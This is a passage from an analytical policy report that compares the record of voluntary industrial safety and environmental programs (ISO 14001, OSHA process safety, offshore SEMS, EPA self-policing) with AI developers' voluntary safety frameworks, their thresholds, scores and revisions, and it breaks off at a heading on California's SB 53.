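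Such a count gives weak and strong studies the same weight. One of the eight favorable studies had no uncertified plants for comparison, so it could not separate the standard's effect from the general decline in American toxic emissions. Four of the six studies that found no difference compared simple averages for at most 126 plants or firms, and could easily have missed a modest benefit. Summaries can also be unreliable. According to the list, a study of Quebec paper mills found a reduction in one water pollutant and no significant change in another, but Blackman reports that the same study linked certification to increases in some kinds of water pollution.

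Whether certified plants appear to perform better also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Jeong and Lee (2022) studied 2,690 South Korean plants and found that certification reduced pollution but made plants less energy-efficient. Certified plants had installed more pollution-control equipment, which needs energy to run.

The reviews suggest that certification is often associated with better performance, especially in studies with larger samples, but few studies can show that certification was the cause. None of the evidence supports treating a certificate as proof that a plant is clean.

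### Certificates with little behind them

Statistical studies usually record whether a plant is certified, not how its managers use the system. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) looked inside nine certified Canadian organizations and found that adopting the standard tended to produce ceremonial behavior, meant to make the organization appear to conform. In his subtitle, he asks whether the standard is a "rational myth", sociologists' term for a practice that organizations adopt because outsiders consider it sensible, whether or not it works.

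At the imaginary furniture factory, ceremonial adoption might mean that someone fills in a year of drum weights the week before the auditor arrives. The policy hangs in the lobby and the training register has the right signatures, but workers still leave the lids off. An auditor who visits for a few days may struggle to tell this factory from one that uses its system. A sample of nine organizations can show that such behavior exists, but it is too small to show how common it is.

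Customers seem to influence how seriously a plant takes the standard. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply, depending on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, the penalties they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. This fits King and colleagues' account of certificates as signals to buyers. A supplier has little commercial reason to do more than obtain the certificate if its customer only asks to see it, but it has to run the system properly if the customer sends inspectors, much as chemical distributors did when manufacturers inspected them.

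Aravind and Christmann (2011) connected these differences to pollution. They compared toxic emissions at 72 American facilities and assessed how thoroughly the certified ones had implemented the standard. On average, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly. Facilities that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than uncertified ones, while those with low-quality implementation did not differ from uncertified ones. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes low implementation as investing little time or money in maintaining and updating the system.

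### How an average near zero can hide real gains

Suppose 100 plants earn a certificate. At 30 of them, managers use the system to find and fix problems, and emissions fall by 10% relative to similar uncertified plants. The other 70 do the paperwork and change nothing.

| Certified plants | Number | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| System in daily use | 30 | −10% |
| Paperwork only | 70 | 0% |
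| All certified plants | 100 | −3% |

Suppose that emissions also vary for unrelated reasons, such as a new product or a broken filter, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A researcher comparing these 100 plants with 100 uncertified ones would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The typical result would be a 3% reduction, with a range from an 8.5% reduction to a 2.5% increase, so the researcher would report no significant effect. Comparing only the 30 serious plants with the uncertified ones would widen the margin to about 8 points, but the 10% reduction would still exceed it.

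The average could be zero if some plants got worse. If emissions rose by 15% at 20 of the 70 paperwork-only plants, perhaps because managers assumed the auditor was handling the problem, the increase would cancel the gains at the 30 serious plants.

Differences in plant size or initial pollution can affect an average similarly. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) estimates certification's effect separately at different levels of toxic releases among American makers of transportation equipment. It concludes that encouraging certification might be an effective government strategy for large firms.

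Aravind and Christmann's result does not prove that the standard caused the gain at well-run plants. Nobody assigned the 30 plants to take their systems seriously. They may have had better managers, who kept the system up to date and would have reduced emissions even without the standard.

The distinction matters to a government considering compulsory certification. If the system itself produces the 10% reduction, the government could gain a great deal by making sure that plants use it, for example through unannounced visits. If the reduction comes from good managers, compulsory certification would mainly add to the paperwork-only group, because many of the newly certified plants would have managers who had seen no use for the system.

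## Voluntary practices backed by law: chemical plants, offshore drilling and self-policing

US regulators have twice made management systems compulsory after industry groups wrote voluntary versions. In 1992, OSHA required plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals to run a program for preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. In 2010, the offshore regulator required every oil and gas operator in federal waters to follow a practice that the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), had until then only recommended.

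These rules are the closest precedents for codifying a safety framework, but nobody has cleanly measured their effect on accidents. Each rule covered a whole industry, so researchers had no obvious group of similar, uncovered firms for comparison. They did have a comparison group when they studied plants that promised the EPA to police themselves, but no law required those promises.

### The process safety rule of 1992

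Between October 1989 and May 1991, four accidents at American plants killed 51 people. OSHA had no rule that dealt directly with such disasters, because its standards for toxic substances mainly covered daily exposure. If a plant had done too little to prevent a large release, inspectors had to rely on employers' general legal duty to protect workers and use industry standards to support their case. So the industry's voluntary standards already carried some legal weight.

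OSHA drew on two industry documents when it chose which chemicals its new rule would cover, according to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the rule. One was a recommendation from Organization Resources Counselors, an industry consulting group, that OSHA regulate how plants manage their hazards. The other was Recommended Practice 750, a guide that API published in 1990. The notice's history of industry efforts also lists a process safety report that the chemical association had written for its members, but does not name the Responsible Care code on preventing fires and explosions.

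The rule closely resembled existing practice. An oil company's witness told OSHA that the rule and API's guide were similar and that both would make workplaces safer. API and the chemical association supported OSHA's approach. According to *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules*, an Oil & Gas Journal report on the 1990 proposal, the main changes were expected to be more record-keeping and penalties for plants that ignored generally accepted practices.

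Congress then limited how much OSHA could adjust the rule. In November 1990, four months after the proposal, it ordered the agency to issue a process safety standard with 14 specified elements. The White House budget office suggested letting each firm use its own hazard analysis to decide which of the other requirements it needed to meet. OSHA replied that the law did not allow this, and industry witnesses argued that the requirements depended on one another.

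Suppose a plant keeps 12,000 pounds of a flammable solvent in one process, above the rule's 10,000-pound threshold. The plant must record the hazards, analyze what could go wrong, write operating procedures and train its workers. It must also maintain critical equipment, control changes to the process, investigate serious accidents and near misses, and audit its own compliance. But the plant chooses most of its safeguards itself, based on its own analysis.

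An inspector can easily establish that a plant has no hazard analysis, but proving that an analysis is poor is much harder. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) notes that enforcing such broad duties can require judgment from inspectors and trust in the firm's ability and willingness to comply.

OSHA also decided not to require covered plants to report their locations to it, because other laws already required similar reports. It planned to get the information from the EPA. The rule strengthened inspectors' powers but did not provide them with a register of covered plants.

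### The predicted 80% reduction

OSHA predicted that the rule would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic accidents by at least 80% after five years. The budget office called the rule's effectiveness uncertain, and OSHA's evidence was thin. Air Products and Chemicals, a manufacturer, had data suggesting that a comprehensive program could reduce accidents and injuries by 97.5%. A consultant who had worked with 500 companies reported that safety programs improved by a median of nearly 75% at those committed to long-term work. At a power plant project, accidents fell by only 56%. OSHA argued that a broader program with the force of law could reasonably achieve another 25 percentage points.

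Most of these figures came from firms that had chosen to invest in safety, so they are weak evidence about firms that act only because the law requires it. The consultant's figure also measured the quality of programs, which may improve more than accident rates do.

The budget office asked OSHA to consider letting the rule expire after five years unless it significantly reduced accidents. OSHA refused, partly because plants would need five years to put the whole rule into effect. It said it might amend the rule if later experience or a cost-benefit study showed a need. The refusal was reasonable, but it left OSHA with no deadline for showing that the rule worked, even though the agency expected compliance to cost industry $863.5 million a year at first, before any savings.

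Accident rates at chemical plants appear to have fallen. The average rate for 1995 to 2010 in the 2014 working paper on Responsible Care's audits was roughly half the rate for 1988 to 2001 in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, but the samples differ and the periods overlap. Both also include accidents that OSHA's rule was not meant to prevent. The 1990 law also required the EPA to mandate risk management plans, so even a real fall would not show what OSHA's rule had achieved.

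Comparing plants just above a chemical's threshold with plants just below it could understate the rule's benefits. OSHA expected some small businesses to get below the threshold, and so avoid the rule, by ordering smaller shipments or storing chemicals in separate places. Those plants might be safer as a result, but the comparison would treat them as unaffected by the rule.

OSHA's process safety management rule had been in force for almost 13 years when a cloud of hydrocarbon vapor exploded at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on March 23, 2005, killing 15 people and seriously injuring 180. *OSHA Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals*, an article in the workplace safety magazine ISHN, uses the disaster as its case study of a violation. The explosion shows that a legal duty to manage risk did not ensure that a large company managed it well, but it can't show how many other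 disasters the rule prevented.

### Offshore drilling under a voluntary program

The offshore program grew out of criticism of government inspections. An expert committee reviewed those inspections in 1990, according to the National Academies' *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* (2012). Inspectors used a checklist that mostly covered equipment, which encouraged operators to believe that they were safe if they passed. Yet most offshore accidents in 1982, which the committee treated as a representative year, involved operating procedures, maintenance or human error.

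The regulator, then called the Minerals Management Service, encouraged the industry to write a management standard, and API produced Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75) in 1993. RP 75 advised companies to plan, organize and measure safety as they did the rest of their business, and the regulator encouraged them to adopt it voluntarily.

In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of offshore production reported having a program, according to *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010), from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which replaced the Minerals Management Service in 2010. By 2006, the share of production had fallen to about 60%. In 2009, 54% of operators had a program, and some of those programs left out parts of RP 75.

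The 2009 figure is based on companies and the earlier ones on production, so comparing them does not establish a further decline. The earlier figures also came from a survey of operators, and BOEMRE described the industry's voluntary data as incomplete and unverified. Some of the apparent decline after 1998 may be due to operators that stopped reporting. By 2010, all the most active operators had a program, which suggests that the companies without one were mostly smaller. Even allowing for these problems with the data, many companies still had no program after 16 years of encouragement.

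### What the offshore rule changed

The regulator had been considering a compulsory program since 2006. In June 2009, it proposed requiring four parts of RP 75: hazard analysis, operating procedures, control of changes, and equipment maintenance. Most commenters wanted the program to stay voluntary, arguing that the industry already had an excellent safety record and that a compulsory program would prevent no more accidents than a voluntary one. Some suggested imposing it only on operators with poor records, but BOEMRE rejected this because past performance was not the only guide to future risk.

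On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. BOEMRE's *SEMS Fact Sheet* notes that the regulator had proposed the rule before the explosion. The final version, published that October, went further and required all of RP 75. BOEMRE attributed this to comments asking for a complete program, but only five comments had recommended adopting all of RP 75. The disaster probably did more than the comments to make the broader rule politically possible.

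| | Voluntary practice | 2010 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Having a program | Operator's choice | Compulsory for every operator |
| Contents | As much of RP 75 as the operator adopted | All of RP 75, plus extra duties on records, contractors and the safety of individual jobs |
| Audits | Recommended; the company's own staff could conduct them | Compulsory; the company's own qualified staff could still conduct them, but the regulator received the results |
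| Data on injuries and hours worked | Reported voluntarily | Reporting compulsory |
| Consequence of falling short | None under RP 75 | Citation, fine, probation or loss of the right to operate |

The regulation, reproduced in e-CFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (2011), required operators to "develop, implement, and maintain" a program, so they had to follow their programs as well as write them. BOEMRE could cite an operator after an inspection or order an independent audit, and would consider a fine if a violation caused or threatened actual harm. It said it would take into account whether an operator had reported its own problems with a schedule for fixing them, and would be more likely to issue a citation if the operator missed that schedule.

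In September 2011, the regulator proposed to replace company auditors with independent ones, give workers the authority to stop unsafe work, and involve them in designing programs. The revised rule added independent audits (*Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, Federal Register, 2013). In 1990, the expert committee opposed letting private contractors take over inspections because it thought operators would leave safety to the contractors. Auditing a management system is a narrower job than inspecting a platform, but it carries some of the same risk.

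The regulator also cannot legally require contractors to follow the rule and has to reach them through the operators that hire them. Contractors do at least 80% of offshore work, according to *Gulf Drilling Safer 13 Years After BP Spill, But Major Gaps Remain*, a summary of press coverage from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

Codification also tied the legal duty to one edition of the standard. The 2010 rule adopted the 2004 edition of RP 75, which API had reaffirmed in 2008. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over offshore safety in 2011. Its *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) explains that a newer edition of an industry standard has no legal force until the government issues another rule. BSEE's 2026 rule added 23 industry standards and updated the references to 40 others, but its summary of the safety documents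 covers equipment, structures and well work, and doesn't mention RP 75. Fixing an edition stops an industry from weakening its legal duties by rewriting its own standard, but it also means that improvements remain voluntary until the regulator adopts them in a new rule.

### What the offshore evaluations could measure

BOEMRE based its proposal on 33 major accident investigations, 1,443 incident analyses and 3,132 citations. It found that most incidents involved human factors, not equipment failure. The finding supports the argument that operators needed to manage people and procedures better, but it doesn't show that operators with a program had fewer accidents. In the final rule, BOEMRE acknowledged that it could not precisely quantify the benefits.

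The regulator asked the National Academies committee that reported in 2012 for a method of judging whether an individual operator's program was effective, and excluded the adequacy of the rule itself from the committee's task. The committee examined nine methods, and the Transportation Research Board, which ran the study, recommended a holistic approach that would also consider an operator's safety culture. This approach could help an inspector distinguish a program that works in practice from one that exists only on paper, but it does not estimate how many accidents the rule prevented.

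Rare disasters make that estimate especially difficult. Suppose a blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon would happen on average every 20 years without the rule and every 40 years with it. The chance of having none in 15 years would be about 47% without the rule and 69% with it. Fifteen years without a blowout on that scale would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule worked, even if it had halved the risk. Trends in smaller incidents are easier to measure, but the Transportation Research Board warned in 2018 that they may not show whether regulation is preventing catastrophes.

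Researchers might still have been able to make a partial comparison of how injuries and small spills changed among the 46% of operators that had no program in 2009 and among those that already had one, since the rule required more of the first group. But the groups differed in size and activity, and reporting of injuries and hours worked became compulsory only with the rule, so the earlier data came from operators that chose to report. The Department of the Interior's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2018) also lists separate offshore rules from 2012 and 2016, including one on well control. These rules may have affected large drillers and small producers differently.

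By 2023, experts convened by the National Academies had concluded that drilling in the Gulf was much safer than in 2010, though progress had been uneven. They could not attribute the improvement to the compulsory program alone. According to the workplace safety magazine Safety+Health, they still found it difficult to fully assess how the industry managed its largest risks, because some measures of safety performance were undeveloped. Some companies also did not take part in the system for reporting near misses.

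The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) notes that regulators had not followed recommendations to add a goal of reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Similar language entered the well control rules in 2016. Adding this goal to the management rule would give the regulator firmer grounds for rejecting a program that was complete and well documented but left too much danger in place.

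### Plants that promised to police themselves

Since 1995, the EPA has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Under this Audit Policy, a company also commits to checking its compliance systematically. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003, ranging from missing paperwork to failure to install required pollution controls.

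Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether facilities that reported their own violations later had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks. They matched each of these facilities with others in the same industry that had identical numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had reported a violation. The analysis used fixed effects and ran from two years before the report to five years after it. Data on accidental releases came from the facilities that had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory.

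The table shows how facilities that reported violations changed relative to their matches.

| Facilities that reported violations | Accidental releases | Government inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20% | −17% |
| No violations or enforcement actions on record in the past two years | −23% | −23% |
| Violations or enforcement actions on record | −7%, not significant | No detectable change |

Overall, facilities averaged about 0.35 fewer releases a year, down from 1.7. Self-policing seems to have worked mainly at plants that already obeyed the law, although the difference between these plants and the others was significant only at the 10% level. Regulators also appear to have distinguished between the two groups, since they reduced inspections only for plants with clean records.

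This is stronger evidence than anything available for the two compulsory rules, because it includes a comparison group and measurements from before and after the commitment. But the facilities still chose to report, so a change of management could explain both the report and the improvement. The facilities also reported their own accidental releases, and those with clean records had fewer inspectors checking on them.

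### Surveillance and explicit threats

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) later examined when commitments like these led to real improvements in compliance, using data on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

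Close surveillance and explicit threats can give managers different reasons to act. For example, two factories might promise to audit themselves. Inspectors visit the first often, so its managers expect someone to notice if the audits stop. The second makes its promise after the EPA threatens it with a penalty. If the promise makes the threat go away, its managers have got what they wanted before doing any audits. Short and Toffel also argue that enforcement can strengthen or undermine managers' sense that they ought to comply.

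A selection effect could produce the same pattern. Regulators are likely to threaten companies they already distrust, and may know things about them that do not appear in their compliance records. Those companies might have broken their promises even without the threats.

Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. The threats they studied came before a voluntary promise, whereas the penalties in a law that makes a safety plan binding are for breaking the plan. Their results therefore don't imply that such a law should avoid penalties. Their finding about surveillance applies more easily, since a regulator has to discover a broken promise before it can impose a fine.

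## AI developers' safety frameworks before the law required them

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American law required an AI developer to have a safety framework or follow one it had adopted. These voluntary frameworks had even fewer common rules than early Responsible Care, and each developer judged its own compliance.

By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, and eight others had promised one but not produced it. The 12 included almost every leading American developer, so there is little sign that the program mainly attracted the worst performers. The companies differed in how much they promised, and several later weakened their promises. Nobody has measured whether the frameworks made AI safer. AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, and catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure.

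### One threshold, from test to release

A framework is a series of if-then promises. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

One such threshold, called CBRN-3, appeared in the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied from May 2025 to February 2026. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, reproduces the definition.

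Anthropic ran tests to find out how close a model was. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers to a public set of biology questions.

A model that reached the threshold needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3. These included programs called classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. They also included stronger security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Staff reported on the model's abilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company was supposed to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*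 quotes the original policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outpaced its safety procedures.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) later explained that testing had been less decisive than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that it is high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. When the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

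The best evidence that a framework changed what a developer did comes from Anthropic, which credits its safety policy with pushing it to build better classifiers. But this is the company's own account, and a company worried enough about biological weapons to write the policy might have built the classifiers anyway.

Other developers set the threshold for the same danger differently. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, and Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. A new model that helps a novice a great deal, but no more than a competitor's existing model does, could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Meta's.

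### How the frameworks spread

The first promises to a government were more general. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet provided access by late April 2024.

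METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks. The UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, said the signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

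The Seoul commitments required each company to assess its models' risks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

The companies had until a summit in Paris in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with one in September 2024. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted 12, although the one from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was still a draft. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were willing to publish. METR still counted 12 that December, so the deadline did little for the rest.

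METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two others published something different: IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The six without a framework include all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI), and two other prominent Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

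Companies have kept making voluntary promises since the first laws took effect. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

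### Scores on the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether all 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats, and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

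The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

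Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average score was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is too high to be consistent with its company scores.) They did best on labeling AI-generated images and audio, with an average of 92%, but companies that made no such products received the points automatically.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Scores may also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

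The study can't show whether signing changed anything either. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect. They recommend that companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, scored the text of each of the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A firm promise such as "we will" scored higher than a discretionary one such as "we may consider".

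The table combines SaferAI's scores with METR's findings on which frameworks set conditions for halting a model's release or development. Both cover policies in force in 2025.

| Developer | SaferAI score | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
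| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

All 20 Seoul signatories had promised to halt development or release if necessary, but only six had a policy with conditions for halting both. Even these conditions were often loose. SaferAI found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their passages on pausing.

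The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. But they also suggest that developers had learned little from one another's good practice. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest on governance, where the best existing provisions would have earned 75% and the median was 20%, even though measures such as a board risk committee or an internal auditor don't depend on new science.

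Raters disagree about individual companies. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which judged more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company it ranked third. The ratings are more reliable as evidence that promises were generally vague than as a ranking of developers.

They also measure what developers promise rather than what they do. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Outsiders noticed the missing document, but they would have had much more trouble detecting a badly run test or a safeguard that didn't work.

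Independent audits could have helped, but few frameworks firmly promised them. G42 committed to annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Audits under Responsible Care and ISO 14001 had much the same limit.

### Revisions and the promise to pause

A developer can have good reasons to revise its framework, because some early thresholds were bound to be poorly chosen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. It is hard to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or removes an inconvenient requirement, especially when the developer doesn't explain it.

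xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them in July, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them fuller versions of its publications.

Google DeepMind loosened several provisions of its safety framework in 2025. One threshold had referred to AI substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It now refers only to "historical rates". The new framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. But it covers more kinds of danger than most frameworks, including manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions.

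SaferAI's researchers found no clear justification for the weaker wording in either company's framework, though they acknowledge that a company can simplify its public document while strengthening its internal practice. OpenAI also dropped a useful promise in its first framework to make a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. By 2025, no developer's framework contained a clear commitment to do this.

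In February 2026, Anthropic made the most disputed change. Its earlier policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing if it could not provide them. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not.

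The company gave three reasons: it could not tell from its tests how dangerous a model was, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could provide some of the safeguards for future models alone. It also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

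Whether this argument succeeds depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. Suppose three developers are equally advanced and one pauses for three months. If the other two carry on, dangerous models arrive just as soon, and the cautious developer has less influence over them. But a pause could give everyone more time if it persuaded a competitor or a government to act, or if the developer that paused was well ahead. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before learning what keeping it would do.

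Critics were more concerned about trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense of the change on the discussion site LessWrong, conceded that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One critic recalled in a reply that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

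The old promise was less absolute than many of them believed. The previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Some duty to delay also remains. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an imagined scenario on LessWrong, quotes an appendix under which Anthropic must delay until it loses its lead over competitors or can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

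Anthropic also added new duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report. It must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reported that it had met one goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months early. These reports give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did, but the company sets the goals, can change them and grades itself.

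In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. Anthropic can evidently slow down without a binding promise to do so, but no published rule allowed outsiders to predict this delay or allows them to insist on another.

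### Whether the program attracted weak performers

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms outside it. Researchers can't make the same comparison for AI because they have no common measure of how dangerous each developer's conduct is, and few leading developers went without a voluntary safety framework.

The available scores don't support the idea that careless companies were the keenest to join; if anything, they suggest the opposite. Ten companies made both the White House and the Seoul commitments. The eight that went on to publish a framework had averaged about 68% on the White House promises, and the two that didn't, IBM and Inflection, had averaged 45%. However, two companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and both measures favor companies that publish a lot.

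Adverse selection in the usual sense therefore explains little here. The greater problem is that companies with very different promises can all claim to have a safety framework. A customer or legislator who knows only that a framework exists cannot tell one that scores 34% from one that scores 8%. King and Lenox's comparison of Responsible Care to a smoke screen applies to AI frameworks too, although these are public and anyone can compare them.

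Even a strong promise can be misleading. SaferAI found that, for 16 of its 65 criteria, the best provision was in a framework from outside the five leading developers. Those smaller or less advanced companies may have had better ideas, but they may also have found it easy to promise strict precautions for dangerous models that they were unlikely to build soon.

### Who could punish a developer

A developer that broke its framework could not lose a certification, because it had none, and the Seoul commitments carried no penalty for companies that published nothing. Any punishment could come only from journalists, employees, customers or investors.

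Employees probably had the most influence, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. This is plausible, but Amodei heads Anthropic, which benefits from this account, and companies that take an interest in a practice may not adopt it.

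Staff can also put pressure on their own employer. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026. On the day its shares began trading, a former employee spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. When Amodei announced the training delay, he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself. The pressure may have contributed to these steps, but the company had not restored its old promise to pause.

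Press coverage worked best when a failure was easy to see, such as a missing framework or a deleted promise, but it did not stop the eight Seoul signatories from missing their deadline. Customers have sometimes enforced voluntary programs in other industries. Carmakers, for example, favored suppliers with ISO 14001 certificates. There is no comparable evidence that large customers have refused to buy from an AI developer because its framework was weak.

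Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors don't punish caution, because it covers one morning's trading in one company and because rumors of a code-breaking discovery at Anthropic had circulated over the preceding weekend.

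## California's SB 53 and its first year

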